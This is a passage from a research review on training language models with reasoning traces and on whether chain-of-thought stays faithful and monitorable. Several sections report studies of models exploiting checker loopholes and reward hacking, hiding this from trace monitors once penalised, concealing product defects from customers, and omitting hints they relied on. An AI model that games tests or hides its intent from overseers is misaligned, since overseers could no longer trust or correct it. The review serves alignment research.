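Training on explanations also hurt a newer and larger model. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B to detect harmful combinations of images and text. Adding machine-written explanations to the labels lowered the model's score on three of four datasets, on one of them from 74.2 to 38.3. The paper attributes this to the model learning a template for explanations, but poor explanations in the training data could also have caused it. On that same dataset, reinforcement learning scored 77.0 when it rewarded both the verdict and the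 reasoning, and 55.0 when it rewarded only the verdict.

### Mazes and other mazes' traces

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the content of a trace matters by training models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through 30 × 30 mazes. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest sum of steps travelled and estimated steps to the goal. The trace records each cell when the algorithm adds it to the list or finishes with it, so a program can replay the trace and find any illegal move.

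Some models were trained on correct traces. Others were trained on the same mazes and correct paths, but each maze was paired with a trace from another maze. The table shows the share of test mazes solved.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Answers only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same type | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
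| Without loops | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Same type | not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Caves | not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then a correct path. On familiar mazes, the trace error rate was 2% for the model trained on mazes without loops and 19% for the one trained on mazes with random walls. In a separate experiment with fewer training mazes, the rate rose from 12% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 48% on the hardest.

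The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the others or much better. Their traces described a different maze, so they must have been solving the given one some other way. Writing a trace still helped, since the answers-only model did badly. It may have given the network more computation before answering, or taught it how cells in a grid connect. Valmeekam and colleagues think consistency matters more than meaning, because models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces did worse than those trained on either kind alone.

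A model that uses its trace also inherits the mistakes in it. Across all the test mazes, the checker couldn't parse 36% of the traces from the loop-free model trained on correct traces, compared with 10% from its swapped counterpart. This difference may explain some of the swapped models' lead.

Further training on outcome rewards didn't reliably reduce errors in the traces. It raised the random-wall model's accuracy from 56% to 89%, but that model's trace error rate also rose, from 19% to 57%. The loop-free model's trace error rate stayed below 3%.

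### The same test on a pretrained model

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on a large body of text. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the traces written in ordinary sentences.

| Test mazes | Answers only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
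| Caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Random walls | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

The paper presents this as preliminary support for its main finding, because the swapped model did far better than Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning. But the original model solved only 1.3% of loop-free mazes, perhaps because it hadn't learned the answer format. Compared with training on answers alone, swapped traces made almost no difference on three kinds of maze and made results worse on the fourth. Correct traces added 21 points on the corridor mazes, where every correct path came with a valid trace. So the content of the traces mattered for the pretrained model, at least on mazes fairly similar to the training mazes. In the caves, however, two thirds of its correct paths came with invalid traces.

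The from-scratch experiment shows that a network can benefit from writing text unrelated to its problem. Large pretrained models may not use their traces this way, because they have already learned the usual meanings of the words in a trace, while a network trained from scratch has learned only the pairings in its training data.

Even among small models trained from scratch, whether imitating written reasoning reduces reliance on shortcuts depends on the task. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models of 124 million parameters on artificial school mathematics problems that needed up to 15 operations. A program could check every step. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

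| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Opening scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Models did better with no trace at all (last row) than the 82% they reached with swapped traces. On long problems, only traces about the right problem helped, but they didn't have to be fully readable. Scrambling the words in the opening sentences, about a fifth of the text, did not lower accuracy, although no trace then passed the checker.

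The model trained on correct traces had the same weakness as in the mazes. Its trace error rate was 0.5% at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23. About half of the flawed traces at 23 operations were well formed and had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. A reader would notice this only by comparing the trace with the problem.

### Cues that stop working

In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues ran the clearest 2026 test of a planted cue. They trained a small six-layer network from scratch on traces that evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. For add(square(double(2)), 1), the trace doubles 2 to get 4, squares 4 to get 16 but keeps only the 6, and adds 1 to get 7.

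The researchers arranged the training problems so that a feature of the trace always agreed with the final answer. In one version, a number returned deep inside the calculation equaled the answer. They then tested the network on problems of the same format where this agreement no longer held, and counted how often its answer followed the feature.

| Cue | Accuracy, cue intact | Accuracy, cue broken | Answers following the broken cue |
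|---|---|---|---|
| A number returned deep in the trace | 100.0% | 7.0% | 92.7% |
| A hidden intermediate number | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| Odd or even position of the answer | 100.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% |

With three other cues, based on combinations of numbers in the trace, accuracy fell to between 1% and 15%, and 70% to 88% of answers followed the cue. The network had learned the shortcut even though its training text showed correct, step-by-step reasoning.

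Yang and colleagues explain this through a preference for simple rules. Let $|f|$ be the length of the shortest description of a rule $f$. Their definition of a shortcut is a rule $r$ that agrees with the intended rule $f^*$ on all the training data and has

$$|r|<|f^*|$$

Copying a number has a shorter description than evaluating an expression, and it is consistent with the training data. A learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its data will therefore copy.

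A second version of the network learned from the same calculations but saw only one subproblem of the trace at a time. It still scored between 86% and 99.7% when the cues no longer predicted the answer. The remedy was to hide the misleading text, which is easy when the experimenter planted it and knows where it is.

The experiment has no model trained on answers alone, so it can't show whether imitating traces increased or reduced reliance on cues. In the copying example, the number to copy appeared only in the trace, so the trace itself supplied the cue. The cues also agreed with the answer in every training example, which makes the test harsher than most real data would.

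Results were better on a milder test by Puduppully and colleagues, who trained a model only on questions that asked for the last quantity in a chain of calculations, then asked it for an earlier one. A model that always calculated to the end of the chain and reported the result would have failed, but theirs answered 87% of problems generated with 20 operations correctly. The training still had some effect, since the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and most of those steps led towards the quantity that the original question had asked for.

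The cue can also be in the question. In the modular arithmetic experiments of *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), some prompts contained a number that correlated directly with the solution. Models trained on step-by-step traces skipped steps more often on those prompts throughout training.

### Giving less weight to suspicious examples

In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) change how much the model learns from each training example rather than changing the traces. Each example pushes the network's weights in a direction called its gradient. They suspect that an example teaches a shortcut if its gradient doesn't point the same way as the average gradient on a set of held-out problems, or if most of its gradient comes from the answer tokens rather than the reasoning.

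Let $A$ be the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they agree completely and −1 if they are opposed. Let $R$ be the answer tokens' share of the gradient. With the settings from the main experiment, the suspicion score and the example's weight are

$$S=\max(0,\,0.3-A)+\max(0,\,R-0.5)\qquad\qquad w=e^{-3S}$$

An example with $A=0.5$ and $R=0.4$ has a score of 0 and keeps its full weight of 1. One with $A=-0.1$ and $R=0.8$ has a score of 0.7, so its weight falls to about 0.12.

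The method also edits the gradients of suspicious examples. If $R$ is above 0.5, it halves the part from the answer tokens. If $A$ is below 0.3, it removes the component along the held-out gradient. That component would have made the model worse on the held-out problems when $A$ is negative, but would have helped a little when $A$ is between 0 and 0.3, so in the second case the edit discards something useful.

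Cao and colleagues tested this on a network of 3.2 million parameters with three artificial yes-or-no tasks. In the arithmetic task, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10. The shortcut was to check whether the first number is at least 5, which gives the wrong answer for 7 + 1. Of the 2,000 training examples, 70% followed the shortcut and 30% the true rule.

| Method | Shortcut agrees with the answer | Shortcut contradicts the answer |
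|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| Removing examples the model was very sure of | 74.7% | 54.6% |
| Removing examples estimated to be harmful | 76.0% | 47.7% |
| Reweighting only | 75.2% | 40.1% |
| Editing gradients only | 73.5% | 40.5% |
| Both | 92.5% | 87.9% |

The combined method is well ahead on these averages. The paper reports a 40-point lead on the contradicting questions over the method that removes harmful examples. The lead over the other removal method, which scores higher, is 33 points.

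The method depends heavily on its 500 held-out problems, all of which follow the true rule. The training program uses them to determine which gradient direction is right. To build such a set, someone has to know the shortcut already, or at least be able to collect problems where it fails. If the held-out problems had contained the same mixture as the training data, gradients that taught the shortcut would have looked helpful. None of the eleven comparison methods trained directly on the 500 clean problems, which is the obvious alternative.

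The answer-token test would also miss some shortcuts. Learning from reasoning tokens counts as safer under this test, but the networks in Yang and colleagues' study relied on cues in the reasoning itself. It is unknown whether the method works on long traces in a large model.

### Writing reasoning and using it

Imitation directly trains a model to write reasoning that has the right form and, ideally, valid steps. It also trains the model to base its answer on that reasoning, but only when doing so helps to predict the answer.

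*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) gives an example of a model answering correctly after writing a wrong reasoning trace. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small pretrained model, on correct answers paired with deliberately wrong traces. One question asks where Morus Hasratyan was working while also employed at Haigazian University in the 1960s. The trained model wrote that it needed the fact that Hasratyan worked at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, then gave the correct answer, the History Museum of Armenia. Across their tests, training on wrong traces did not consistently lower accuracy.

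This is to be expected from the training objective, because a model doesn't need the trace if it can find the answer from the question alone. Qwen3-8B could learn to solve nearly all the loop-free mazes from answers alone, so it had little need for a trace on those mazes. By contrast, a small network without a trace could solve only a quarter of the 15-operation problems. The strongest models of late 2026 can probably solve many more problems without a trace. Fine-tuning them on traces for easy problems may mostly teach them how reasoning should look, though none of these experiments used a model larger than 8 billion parameters.

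Better traces only partly address reliance on shortcuts. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that choosing training traces for relevant and coherent steps works better than choosing them by final answer alone. This improves the text the model copies, but a training example with a coherent trace can still contain a cue that lets the model reach the answer without the reasoning. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models on a stronger model's traces before reinforcement learning and left the final answers out of the training text.

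Changing how a trained model scores answers can also make it rely more on its written reasoning, without further training. In *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), researchers replaced the reasoning for GSM8K problems with reasoning for other problems, and the models still got a fair number right. They then took the scores a model gives to possible answers when it sees the reasoning and subtracted the scores it gives when it sees only the question. Accuracy then rose when the supplied reasoning was correct and fell much further when it was irrelevant, because the model was using the reasoning more.

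## Whether the written reasoning is what produces the answer

The fourth premise of the argument for rewarding valid steps is that the model gets its answer from the steps it writes. If it gets the answer some other way, the reward improves the written steps without changing how the model reaches its answer.

### Hints that never reach the trace

The best-known test comes from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and faithful written reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

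Training the model on mathematics and programming with outcome rewards made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for choosing hinted answers that were wrong, regardless of what it wrote in its reasoning. It learned to take the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of six versions of the experiment it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases.

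Those models are nearly two years old, and newer measurements vary widely. In the experiment by Jia, Benton and Easley described earlier, Qwen3-8B acknowledged 89.4% of the hints that changed its answer, though on different questions. In December 2025 OpenAI introduced a set of tests partly inspired by Anthropic's experiment. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found that a reader of leading models' traces could generally, but not always, tell what the models were doing, and that longer traces usually revealed more.

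A model can copy a hint without working through the problem, so hint tests examine models where they least need their written reasoning. A model that follows a professor's guess without mentioning it might still depend on every line of its reasoning when it multiplies large numbers. To find out, researchers have to measure how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning in ordinary tasks.

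### Outcome rewards on forty tasks

In April 2026, Yu and colleagues measured causal importance (how much the answer changes when the written reasoning is cut short) and sufficiency (whether a reader can recover the answer from the written reasoning alone). They chose 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles such as rotating a matrix, counting letters and solving the Tower of Hanoi. For each task, they trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B on 20,000 examples, using only outcome rewards.

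Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so cutting the trace short barely changed the answer. Tasks that started with high scores tended to end with high scores, especially for sufficiency (a rank correlation of 0.62, against 0.40 for causal importance), so outcome training apparently built on the model's existing tendencies.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need its reasoning on the low-scoring tasks, so they repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason finished about 5 points less accurate, on average, than the one trained to answer immediately. On tasks where at least one measure had ended higher, the model trained to reason was 18 points more accurate. This is the study's most direct evidence that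 the model could learn the low-scoring tasks without written reasoning, because it doesn't depend on either measure being a good one.

The traces on such tasks often lost much of their content. When the task was to apply a list of operations to a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its trace shrank to an outline of the operations. Llama-3.2-3B, trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder it had copied from its instructions.

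Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the rest, sufficiency fell in 63% of cases. This is probably because a very large improvement usually requires a procedure the model can't carry out in its activations alone. The 50-point threshold is approximate. On the hardest problems in MATH, outcome training raised accuracy by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, and also raised causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

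Model size made some difference. The 1.5B Qwen model ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks. The 7B model ended with high sufficiency on more tasks, though its causal importance stayed near 0 on some.

The narrow training may also have contributed. Each copy of the model saw thousands of versions of one puzzle, which makes a shortcut specific to that puzzle worth learning. Earlier work reported that traces become more informative in the early stages of outcome training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that this effect depends strongly on the data, and that diverse problems and instruction-following examples are critical to it. Models of late 2026 train on far more varied problems than Yu and colleagues used, so the decline on 19 of 40 puzzles is a poor guide to how common the problem is in those models.

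### Teaching a model to use its trace

For eight tasks where both measures had ended near 0, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on a few traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, prompted to explain each solution as if to a student. They then trained the model on outcome rewards as before.

| Traces used for fine-tuning | Causal importance after training | Sufficiency after training |
|---|---|---|
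| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without fine-tuning and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of traces, so the traces also taught the model something about solving the puzzles. This fits Barzilai and colleagues' finding that outcome rewards can eliminate a sound method if the model rarely completes it at the start. A few dozen examples may be enough for the model to complete the sound method often enough that the rewards reinforce it.

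The second remedy needs no outside traces. Yu and colleagues added one of the two measures to the outcome reward:

$$R=R_{\text{out}}+\text{causal importance}\qquad\text{or}\qquad R=R_{\text{out}}+\text{sufficiency}$$

Causal importance and sufficiency rose, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome rewards alone. Three more runs with the causal importance reward gave similar results, although the outcome-only model learned faster early on. On tasks the model could hardly do, the extra reward didn't reliably help, since it contains no information about how to solve them.

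A model could raise its causal importance without reasoning any better, by delaying the line that settles its answer. To compute the training reward, Yu and colleagues cut the trace at ten evenly spaced points. Suppose a model gives its final answer a chance of 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 from then on. Each of the five early cuts has a divergence of 0.531 bits, so the score is 5 × 0.531 / 10, or about 0.27. If the model delays the decisive line until the last tenth, the score rises to 9 × 0.531 / 10, or about 0.48.

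Delay can't explain the whole result, though. Training on causal importance also raised sufficiency, which that reward didn't include, and the traces contained more concrete steps and calculations. The increase in sufficiency after training on sufficiency is weaker evidence, because gpt-4o-mini both assigned the reward and measured the outcome. That increase also appeared in the stricter version of the test, so the model wasn't simply copying the question into its trace.

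Neither reward checks whether a step is true.

### Rewarding a trace for predicting the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward a trace for how much it reveals about the output that follows. Their measure compares the model's own trace with the other traces it wrote for the same prompt. If $x$ is the prompt, $z$ the trace, $o$ the output and $z_1,\dots,z_K$ the whole group of traces, the score is

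$$\hat I=\log p(o\mid z,x)-\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(o\mid z_k,x)\right)$$

Take a group of four. After its own trace, the model gives the answer ½ with probability 0.9, and after each of the other three it would give that answer with probability 0.1. The average is 0.3, so the score is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. Now suppose the model would answer −50 with probability 0.6 whichever trace it had written. Both terms are equal and the score is 0. (In training, Anwar and colleagues divide the score by the length of the output, rescale it and cap it.)

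They chose −50 as an example of a worrying answer because they had deliberately made the checker in one test accept any negative number as well as the right answer. In that test, Qwen2.5-7B worked on hard mathematics problems. In a programming test, the model could pass by writing code that worked only for the two cases it had seen. In the third test, it translated theorems into Lean, and the checker verified only that the translation compiled, so a trivial statement would pass. A second copy of Qwen2.5-7B read each trace and judged whether the model was using the loophole.

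With only the task reward, the traces in the mathematics and Lean tests came to look like honest attempts while the outputs used the loophole, even though the model had not been penalised for admitting it. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made this mismatch worse in all three tests. In the programming test, the model cheated less for about 400 rounds, then learned to cheat without showing it in its reasoning.

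One printed example concerns two melting snowballs. The model trained to satisfy the monitor worked out in its trace that half the smaller snowball remains, but answered −50. With the new reward added, its trace and answer both gave ½. The correct answer is ⅕, so the reward made the answer match the trace without making either correct.

The new reward eliminated cheating in the programming test, prevented it in the mathematics test, and reduced it in the Lean test. Anwar and colleagues also report that the monitor stayed accurate, but this is partly because the model cheated less. A monitor that labels every trace honest is right whenever the model isn't cheating, so its accuracy rises as cheating falls, even if the traces contain no information about cheating.

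The same difficulty affects one of their most striking results. They took a version of the open model GPT-OSS-120B that had been fine-tuned to conceal product defects from customers and to keep any sign of this out of its traces. It denied the defects in 75.7% of relevant cases. After 200 rounds of training with the new reward and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, it disclosed the defect every time. The monitor's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 100%, but by then there was no deception left to detect. The reward evidently changed what the model did, which is desirable in a customer-service agent but makes the result less useful for learning what the original model was thinking.

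Another experiment raises the same doubt. Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with the reward and counted how often its traces mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate rose from 11.8% to 28.1% with a strong penalty for drift, but fell to 7.2% with a weak one. In both cases the model also became much less likely to carry out harmful requests. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the reward brought existing thoughts into the trace or produced a model that behaves differently.

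Another test, with GPT-OSS-120B, involved no cheating. The researchers first trained the model to write shorter traces, then tried to restore the reasoning it had left out. GPT-5-mini rated the traces for coverage, meaning how much of the reasoning needed to reproduce the output each one included.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on science questions | Coverage (0 to 1) | Median trace, in tokens |
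|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 0.89 | 886 |
| Shortened | 46% | 0.74 | 256 |
| Shortened, then new reward with strong drift penalty | 47% | 0.81 | 341 |
| Shortened, then new reward with weak drift penalty | 46% | 0.86 | 598 |

The table shows almost no change in accuracy for any version, so the model did not need the missing text to reach its answers, at least on these 198 questions. The restored traces, which are about 300 tokens longer, are more useful to a reader.

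Some of these limits follow from the formula. If every trace for the pens problem leads to 16 with near certainty, the score is 0 for all of them, including the sound ones, so the reward cannot be used to separate recall from calculation on problems that are easy for the model. The reward also gives full credit to a trace that states a guess that the model then repeats. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a trace can be informative because it is an after-the-fact explanation or contains part of the output, but they did not observe simple copying in their runs.

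### Punishing talk of shortcuts

Rewards can also make a trace less likely to mention shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts could affect the written reasoning. Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

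If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of them, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop must therefore reflect something other than the number of admissions, perhaps fewer such words in each trace or in traces without a hack. The fourfold rise in unmentioned hacks is the more worrying change, and a developer who tracked only the words would have thought the run was a success.

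In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which the task reward alone could have encouraged.

A calculation shows why a model would learn this. Suppose it earns 1 point for passing a set of tests, loses 0.5 points for mentioning a shortcut, and passes 40% of the time when it attempts the task honestly.

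| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Tries to solve the problem honestly | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 |
| Takes the shortcut and does not mention it | 1.0 |

With the penalty, a model that takes the shortcut scores best by not mentioning it, and an honest attempt scores no higher than that. Doubling the penalty would lower the middle row to 0 and leave the other two unchanged. To favour honest attempts, the developer has to find the shortcut in the solution itself and withhold the point when it appears.

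OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model's bad thoughts doesn't stop most of its misbehaviour and teaches it to hide its intent.

### Should any reward touch the trace?

Many developers have concluded that training should not directly reward or penalise the trace. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run above as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gives two reasons for the policy. First, a model that is never penalised for what it writes in its trace has no incentive to disguise it. Second, outcome training favours the traces that most help the model reach a rewarded answer, so the trace should contain reasoning that the model uses.

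The first reason is strongly supported because penalties or monitors aimed at the trace produced silence in Google's run and in all three of Anwar and colleagues' tests. The second holds only where a trace helps. On the low-scoring ReasoningGym tasks, writing almost no trace worked best, and training led the model to do that.

Under GRPO, rewarding only the output still changes the trace that preceded it, because every token in a response carries the same advantage. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can go wrong. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start producing safe-looking traces too. And because later tokens depend on earlier ones, a safe-looking trace can make a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output also reinforces the trace. The paper proposes a countermeasure for each problem and reports that they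 improved both monitoring and task performance.

People who favour rewarding the reasoning can reply that Google punished admissions, whereas a process reward is given for correct steps. Some evidence supports them. When Yu and colleagues added rewards for the trace, the model used its traces more. The chess models rewarded for accurate claims also followed their written win rates much more often than the outcome-trained models did. Anwar and colleagues argue from their results that developers can train for monitorability.

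The distinction is not entirely clean, because a grader that scores steps can penalize a model for admitting a shortcut even if no one intended that. Suppose a model remembers that the pens problem has the answer 16. If it writes "I remember this puzzle, so the answer must be 16", it earns the point for the answer but none for valid steps. If it writes the three-line calculation instead, it also earns three points for the steps. The honest trace scores lower than the one that conceals the recall, as it did under the penalty for talk of shortcuts. Similarly, if a model guesses a formula from a few small cases, a strict grader would mark "I'm guessing from the pattern" as unjustified, and the model could score higher by presenting the guess as a derivation.

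The two kinds of reward differ when the model has no shortcut available. A penalty for admitting shortcuts gives it no incentive to reason better. With a reward for correct steps, a model that can't remember or guess the answer has to work out the steps, which can then lead it to the answer. So rewarding correct steps is most likely to produce reasoning that the model uses on problems it can't solve any other way. On problems it can already answer, the reward mostly teaches it to write a good explanation.

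None of these experiments trained a model on step-level validity and then measured whether it still acknowledged hints, so nobody knows how much concealment such a reward causes. Yu et al. and Anwar et al. rewarded reliance and informativeness, which a step grader doesn't measure. Their success is a reason to try combining those rewards with a validity reward, but it provides little evidence about what a validity reward would do alone.

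Small amounts of pressure may also do little harm. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning in some training runs, investigated, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

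One possible middle course is to grade only the finished proof and not the reasoning before it, as Shao and colleagues did with their proof-writing system. A developer can then demand a rigorous write-up and still leave the model free to guess, backtrack and admit to doing so in its reasoning. Grading the proof would still put some pressure on the reasoning, for the reasons given in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, but a model that guessed the answer would have no direct incentive to deny it while working.

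### Answering without a trace

Whichever policy developers choose, models are becoming able to do more before they write anything. In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reported on this from inside OpenAI. They found that models reason better without a trace when they start from a base model with lower perplexity. A base model is the network after its initial training on text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts new text:

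$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(\text{token}_i\mid\text{earlier tokens})\right)$$

A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Developers have spent years lowering perplexity because models with lower perplexity are generally more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same strong correlation and asks all the leading laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models.

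Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimated the longest tasks that leading models can complete without any chain of thought, measuring length by the time a person would need. That length has doubled roughly every year. At this rate, a model family that could do one-minute tasks in its activations would manage eight-minute tasks three years later.

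Pachocki and colleagues found that some architectural changes also help models reason without writing their reasoning down. According to draganover, press reports describe OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a looped transformer, a design that can run the same layers several times before producing each token. This allows more computation between tokens, where a grader that scores written steps can't examine it.

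The OpenAI study also measured controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its trace should look like. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase it. Greater controllability would make it easier for a model to write reasoning for a grader's benefit. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on controllability than any model available in October 2026, but nobody noticed at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

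A model that can answer without a trace may still use the trace it writes, and Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. But they expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. The experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests why, since their 3B model didn't use its trace on the puzzles it could learn to solve without one, and a stronger base model will be able to learn more problems that way.

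For problems near the limit of a model's ability, the written steps should still matter, because the network can't fit the whole calculation into its activations. But that limit keeps moving. Developers can find it with the comparison Yu and colleagues used, by having the model answer training problems with and without written steps. Where the two scores are equal, a high mark for the steps is weak evidence about how the model found the answer.
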